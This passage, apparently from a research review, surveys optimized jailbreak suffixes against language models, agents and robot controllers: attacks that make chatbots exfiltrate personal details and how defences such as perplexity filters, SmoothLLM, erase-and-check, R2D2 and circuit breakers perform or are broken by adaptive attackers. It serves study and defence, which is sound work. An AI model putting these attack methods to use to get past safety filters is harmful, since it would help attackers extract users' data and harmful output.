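Fu and colleagues then tried the best strings on two commercial products that probably used similar models. They tested each string once on each of 98 conversations. Mistral's LeChat produced a valid command 85% of the time, and 70% of the words it sent were correct. For ChatGLM, the figures were 99% and 63%. A string designed to collect personal details did so on LeChat with nearly 80% precision. Mistral has since fixed the problem by restricting the display of images in replies, according to *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* (Willison, 2024). The fix blocks the route by which the data left, but it does not make the model ignore such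 strings.

The *Imprompter* agents competently carried out a small harmful task. They had to read a new conversation, judge which words mattered and put them into a working command. By contrast, when the AI-written searches in *Claudini* made a model print "Hacked", the output was the same every time and required no understanding.

The strings are less clearly nonsense, however, because Fu and colleagues usually started the search from a readable instruction, and pieces of it survive in the results. They acknowledge that a reader who already knows what a string does can partly make out its purpose, although its perplexity is many times that of the plain version. Like the garbled text of Duan and colleagues, the strings seem to be corrupted instructions that models decode better than people do. The models also didn't always refuse the plain instruction, since Mistral Nemo followed it 86% of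 the time.

Leaking keywords takes one command, but many harmful tasks take dozens of steps, and small losses of ability at each step could add up. Zhu and colleagues ran nine attacks on a version of Opus 4.6 that its developers had trained to be helpful without refusing. The model had to complete 30 open-ended biology tasks by using tools and delegating to other agents. It scored 58.6% without an attack. The attacks reduced this score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which had reduced performance on single questions by almost nothing, reduced it much more here. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how they adapted the attack to the agent, which interfered with the task instructions, and they regard all the results on agents as preliminary.

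### Robots

Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers often build these models from large language models. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, Jones, Robey and colleagues studied how far the robotic models inherit the weaknesses of language models. Three of GCG's inventors, including Zou, were on the team.

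A robot runs its model repeatedly, each time with a new image and the same instruction. This gives a bad instruction many chances to do damage, but the scene also keeps changing in ways the attacker did not plan for. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a follow-up to this line of work, describes the closest earlier study as an adaptation of suffix attacks to robots. In that study, text added once, at the start of a task, could keep affecting the robot's actions as new images arrived.

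*When Alignment Fails* (2025) adapted GCG to change the parts of an instruction that robots depend on most, such as object names and location words. Some of the changes add a mild negation or a comparison, which alters the instruction's meaning. A robot that goes wrong may then be following the new wording correctly, so the attack is a poor test of whether nonsense can control a robot.

Safety training may also matter less for robots than in chat. A command to move an arm to the left gives the model no reason to refuse, because whether the movement does harm depends on what is there. To show that an attack can make a robot do harm, a test would then need to show the robot carrying out a harmful task from start to finish, adjusting its movements as the scene changes. A persistent effect on the robot's actions isn't enough to show this, since an arm that missed a cup on every attempt would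 also be persistently affected.

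## What blocks optimized suffixes

Suffixes from a GCG search look nothing like ordinary writing, tend to stop working if altered, and leave the request in front of them intact. Each of these properties suggests a defence, and the defence's success rate shows how much the attack depends on that property. Developers can also train the model to resist these suffixes.

### Filtering out strange text

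The simplest defence rejects messages that a language model finds too surprising. A filter computes the message's perplexity,

PPL = exp( −(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where t is the number of tokens, and blocks the message if the result is above a threshold. A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens had a typical probability of 1 in 100.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would block the third sentence because of one extra letter.

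A perplexity threshold of 1,000 is realistic. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, which was also the best single threshold they found. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and high scores were especially common for messages with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages.

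Attack prompts are usually long because they contain a whole request plus a suffix, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both length and perplexity. In their test set, it caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexities were similar to those of normal text.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested filters on five open models. They set each threshold just high enough to let through every plain AdvBench request, and at most 1% of the GCG prompts got past. A second version checked ten tokens at a time, so that a long ordinary passage could not hide a short strange one, and it caught every GCG prompt. The two filters also blocked 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and 11% and 15% with Vicuna. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop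 one harmless message in ten, and suggest sending suspicious messages to other checks instead.

The number of false alarms depends on the scoring model and on what people write. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports almost perfect separation between real chatbot messages and 128 strings from a GCG-based method, with the small model Llama-3.2-1B as the scoring model. Developers use such strings to identify their models, not to attack them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different models are not comparable, so a threshold chosen for one scoring model cannot simply be reused with another.

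Programs can also optimize readable text, however, so an optimized attack doesn't have to be gibberish. *HarmBench* (2024) tested AutoDAN, which starts from handwritten jailbreaks and repeatedly varies and selects them. AutoDAN got Vicuna-7B to answer 89.5% of standard requests, almost the same as the 90.0% for GCG's gibberish suffixes. On the more resistant Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN managed only 0.5%, compared with 34.5% for GCG.

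Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) report in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that readable suffixes can have the same overall perplexity as normal messages. They propose tracking a model's uncertainty about each successive token. Their detector ignores isolated spikes and responds to a sustained rise, which may reveal where the suffix begins.

### Altering the message before the model reads it

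Optimized gibberish is usually fragile. Most of the prompts in *Talking Nonsense* failed when a single token changed. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this fragility as a defence. It makes several copies of a message, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and gets a reply to every copy. A judge then labels each reply harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, *SmoothLLM* returns one of those. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

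Let α be the chance that an altered copy gets a harmless reply. If the N copies behave independently, the chance that the program returns a harmless reply is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.8, one copy gives 80% protection, three give 90% and ten give 99.4%. Voting only helps if most copies get harmless replies. With α = 0.4, three copies give 35%, which is worse than one.

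Without the defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. With random character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies, with a tenth of the characters swapped, reduced the rates to 13.9% and 3.1%.

The defence multiplies the computation needed for every reply by the number of copies. Robey and colleagues note that GCG needs about 256,000 runs of the model to find a suffix, while the defence needs at most about 20 per message. But an attacker with a universal suffix only has to run the search once, while the developer has to run the copies for every message. Altered text is also harder for the model to understand. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

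Heavier changes sometimes appeared to make the attack more successful when there were few copies. The model often replied that the question was "a series of unrelated words and symbols", and judges that look for refusal phrases can count this harmless reply as a jailbreak, which inflated the attack's score.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked this on 7B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that success declines roughly exponentially without reaching zero. For random swaps on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

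success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

The attack's success rate drops below 5% when six characters of the suffix are changed, and levels off at 1.3% with more changes. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the program changes 24 at random. On average, about ten changes will land in the suffix, and there is a 98% chance that at least six will. The chance that a single changed copy stops the attack, α, is then at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, and a vote of ten copies would be almost certain to stop it.

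The guarantee is weaker than it looks because the 5% is an average over many suffixes. If one suffix in twenty survived every change, all its altered copies would succeed and voting would not stop it. The calculation also assumes the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that random character changes reduce ordinary performance too much, and proposes changes that preserve meaning. Jain and colleagues had already tried a similar defense, in which ChatGPT paraphrased each message. This cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix. ChatGPT usually kept the request and dropped the suffix, which suggests that the suffix had no meaning to paraphrase. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of replies to ordinary instructions by 10% to 15%.

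Another defence leaves the text unchanged but splits some of its tokens into smaller ones, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, so the suffix's effect depends partly on how its text is divided into tokens. However, the splitting also raised the share of harmful requests without a suffix that Vicuna answered, from 6% to 11%.

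### Deleting tokens until only the request is left

The third property, that the request stays intact, allows a stronger guarantee. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called erase-and-check. A safety filter checks the whole message, then the message without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. The system rejects the message if the filter flags any version.

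Take again the developer who forbids limericks. A user asks for a limerick about a teapot and adds 15 tokens of nonsense. After 15 deletions, the filter sees only the request, and the suffix cannot affect its verdict because the suffix is no longer there. For harmful requests P and any suffix s of at most d tokens,

E[reject(P + s)] ≥ E[flag(P)],

where each function is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The guaranteed detection rate is thus the filter's detection rate on plain requests, and nobody has to run an attack to measure it. With Llama 2 as the filter, it was 92% on AdvBench requests. A small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task flagged all 120 of its test requests. With a limit of 20 tokens, the two versions correctly passed about 97% and 98% of harmless messages.

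Without the deletions, a version of GCG aimed at the small classifier reduced its detection rate to zero with only 12 tokens.

Checking for a 20-token suffix takes up to 21 runs of the filter. The number grows quickly if the nonsense could be anywhere in the message. Allowing for two extra tokens at arbitrary places took 0.3 seconds per message, and allowing for six took 28 seconds. Kumar and colleagues also developed faster versions without the guarantee. One checked a random 30% of the shortened messages and still caught more than 90% of GCG attacks. The guarantee does not cover suffixes longer than the limit, requests the filter would miss even without a suffix, or attacks that reword the request.

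### Training the model to resist

Unlike the defences so far, training changes the model's weights. It can make a large difference, as the resistance of preference-optimized models to transferred suffixes suggests. *HarmBench* found no relationship between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but it found large differences between families. Training therefore seems to matter more than size. Developers can also change how the model processes a suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues at least halved attack success by weakening the attention that suffixes exploit.

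In adversarial training, the model learns from attacks made against it during training. Jain and colleagues thought GCG was too slow for this and used harmful prompts written by people instead. It barely helped, and suffixes still succeeded 95% of the time. The *HarmBench* researchers found a cheaper way to use GCG itself, in a method named R2D2. They kept a pool of 180 attack strings and, at each training step, improved eight of them with five rounds of GCG. Training then lowered two losses on these strings:

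L_away = −log(1 − p(target response)) and L_toward = −log p(refusal).

One loss makes the agreeable opening less likely, and a second makes a fixed refusal more likely. A third, on ordinary conversations, preserves the model's usefulness.

Across all *HarmBench* requests, GCG succeeded 5.5% of the time against the resulting model and 69.5% against Zephyr 7B, a similar model without R2D2. Some of this improvement comes from learning to refuse at all, since Zephyr's developers had not trained it to refuse and it answered about 65% of the requests without a suffix. Attacks that rewrite the request still worked well. The success rate of one such attack, TAP, fell only from 66.5% to 60.8%.

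Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, took a different approach, which ignores the form of the attack and targets the activations that accompany harmful output. They trained a copy of a model with two losses:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(a, a′)) and L_retain = ‖b − b′‖.

Here a and a′ are the original model's and the copy's activations on harmful text, and b and b′ are their activations on ordinary text. The first loss pushes the copy's activations on harmful text to be at right angles to the original model's, and the second keeps the activations on ordinary text the same. For models that already refuse well, the researchers removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the answers, so that the copy would learn to stop a harmful answer however it had started.

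The table shows their results on HarmBench requests. The "Opening supplied" column gives the results when the attacker writes the first words of the reply. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversation out of 10.

| Model | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Opening supplied | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.8% | 88.7% | 69.5% | 95.0% | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B with R2D2 | 16.5% | 7.8% | 59.9% | 46.9% | 6.00 |
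| Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | 4.9% | 11.2% | 23.3% | 4.9% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 44.5% | 18.7% | 84.9% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1.2% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 3.3% | 8.00 |

R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, the attack used in its training, but circuit breakers did much better against the other attacks and barely reduced conversation quality. They also worked when the attacker supplied the opening of the reply. Qi and colleagues attributed models' weakness to this attack to safety training that covers only the first few tokens. Their remedy, training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, made GCG less successful but did not stop it.

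Circuit breakers are meant to make a harmful reply break down into incoherent text or a refusal. Under the incompetence claim, unfamiliar input should have this effect by itself, but researchers had to train the model to fail this way.

A later test showed that the collapse was avoidable. In their strongest test, Zou, Phan and colleagues had fed the models optimized vectors in place of tokens, and reported success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached 100% with an improved version of that attack. This shows that the models could still write harmful answers, but not that text suffixes work equally well, because users cannot type such vectors.

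More recent work trains reasoning models to recognise how attacks work. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, had a stronger model explain why 1,000 jailbreaks had succeeded against it and how to spot them, then trained smaller models on the explanations. For one 7B model, the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful prompts fell from 66.7% to 6.7%. Its average score on five tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge barely changed, from 64.7% to 65.2%, although it did slightly worse on two of them. The undefended model already complied with most of these harmful prompts, so the result provides little evidence about optimized suffixes in particular.

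### Attackers who adapt

Most of these figures come from attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. In 2023, adapting them seemed hard. When Jain and colleagues made GCG optimize for a low-perplexity suffix as well as a reply that opens by agreeing, its success rate soon fell to about that of plain requests. An attack that Robey and colleagues designed specifically for SmoothLLM did no better than ordinary GCG.

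These results may reflect the weakness of the searches more than the strength of the defences. Jain and colleagues warned that text optimizers might improve rapidly, and the searches in *Claudini* reach far lower losses than GCG. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, called for tests with attacks adapted to each defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* and broke many defences that had done well against fixed sets of attacks. A low success rate for standard GCG therefore shows that a defence is useful against people who copy published suffixes, but it is weak evidence that the defence would stop a determined attacker. Erase-and-check is an exception, because its guarantee holds for every suffix up to the chosen length.

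### Filters around deployed models

Companies often use separate classifiers to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, which makes it hard to tell whether the model or a filter stopped an attack. In the *HarmBench* tests, suffixes made on open models got Claude 2.1 to answer only 2.6% of requests, but the researchers could not switch off Anthropic's filters, so they could not measure the model's own resistance. The same uncertainty may apply to the low success rates on newer closed models.

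An output filter can catch a harmful answer whether gibberish, a readable suffix or a persuasive story produced it. *Foundational Challenges* describes such filters as a very strong baseline if there is a reliable way to recognise harmful output. But the classifiers used as filters are also neural networks, and an attacker can run a search against them, as Boundary Point Jailbreaking does.

There is little public evidence on how deployed filters treat nonsense. When Eshra and colleagues sent garbled prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's filter blocked most of them but let more than a quarter through. The prompts contained no harmful requests, so the gibberish itself apparently triggered the filter.

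### A rule against all nonsense

If a company went further and rejected every message that its filter classed as nonsense, no such message could get a harmful reply, and the no-exceptions claim would be true of the chatbot by design. We would learn nothing about the model behind the filter, which would respond to suffixes exactly as before. Anyone running an open model could leave the filter out.

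The text the filter blocks would also differ from what a person would call nonsense. At a perplexity threshold of 1,000, it blocks "This film is goodd", which everyone understands, but easily passes a request followed by 20 exclamation marks. The exclamation marks did not work as an attack, but Alon and Kamfonas found that such prompts had perplexities below 18, since a repeated token is easy to predict even when it is meaningless.

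Lowering the threshold would catch more nonsense but also block more code, foreign words and typing mistakes. An agent that reads email and web pages would have to apply the rule to that text too, because attackers can hide gibberish there, as Hofer and colleagues did. The rule would also miss readable attacks, whether a person or a program wrote them. The harmful answers those attacks get are just as usable, even though the attacks don't contradict an intuition about nonsense.
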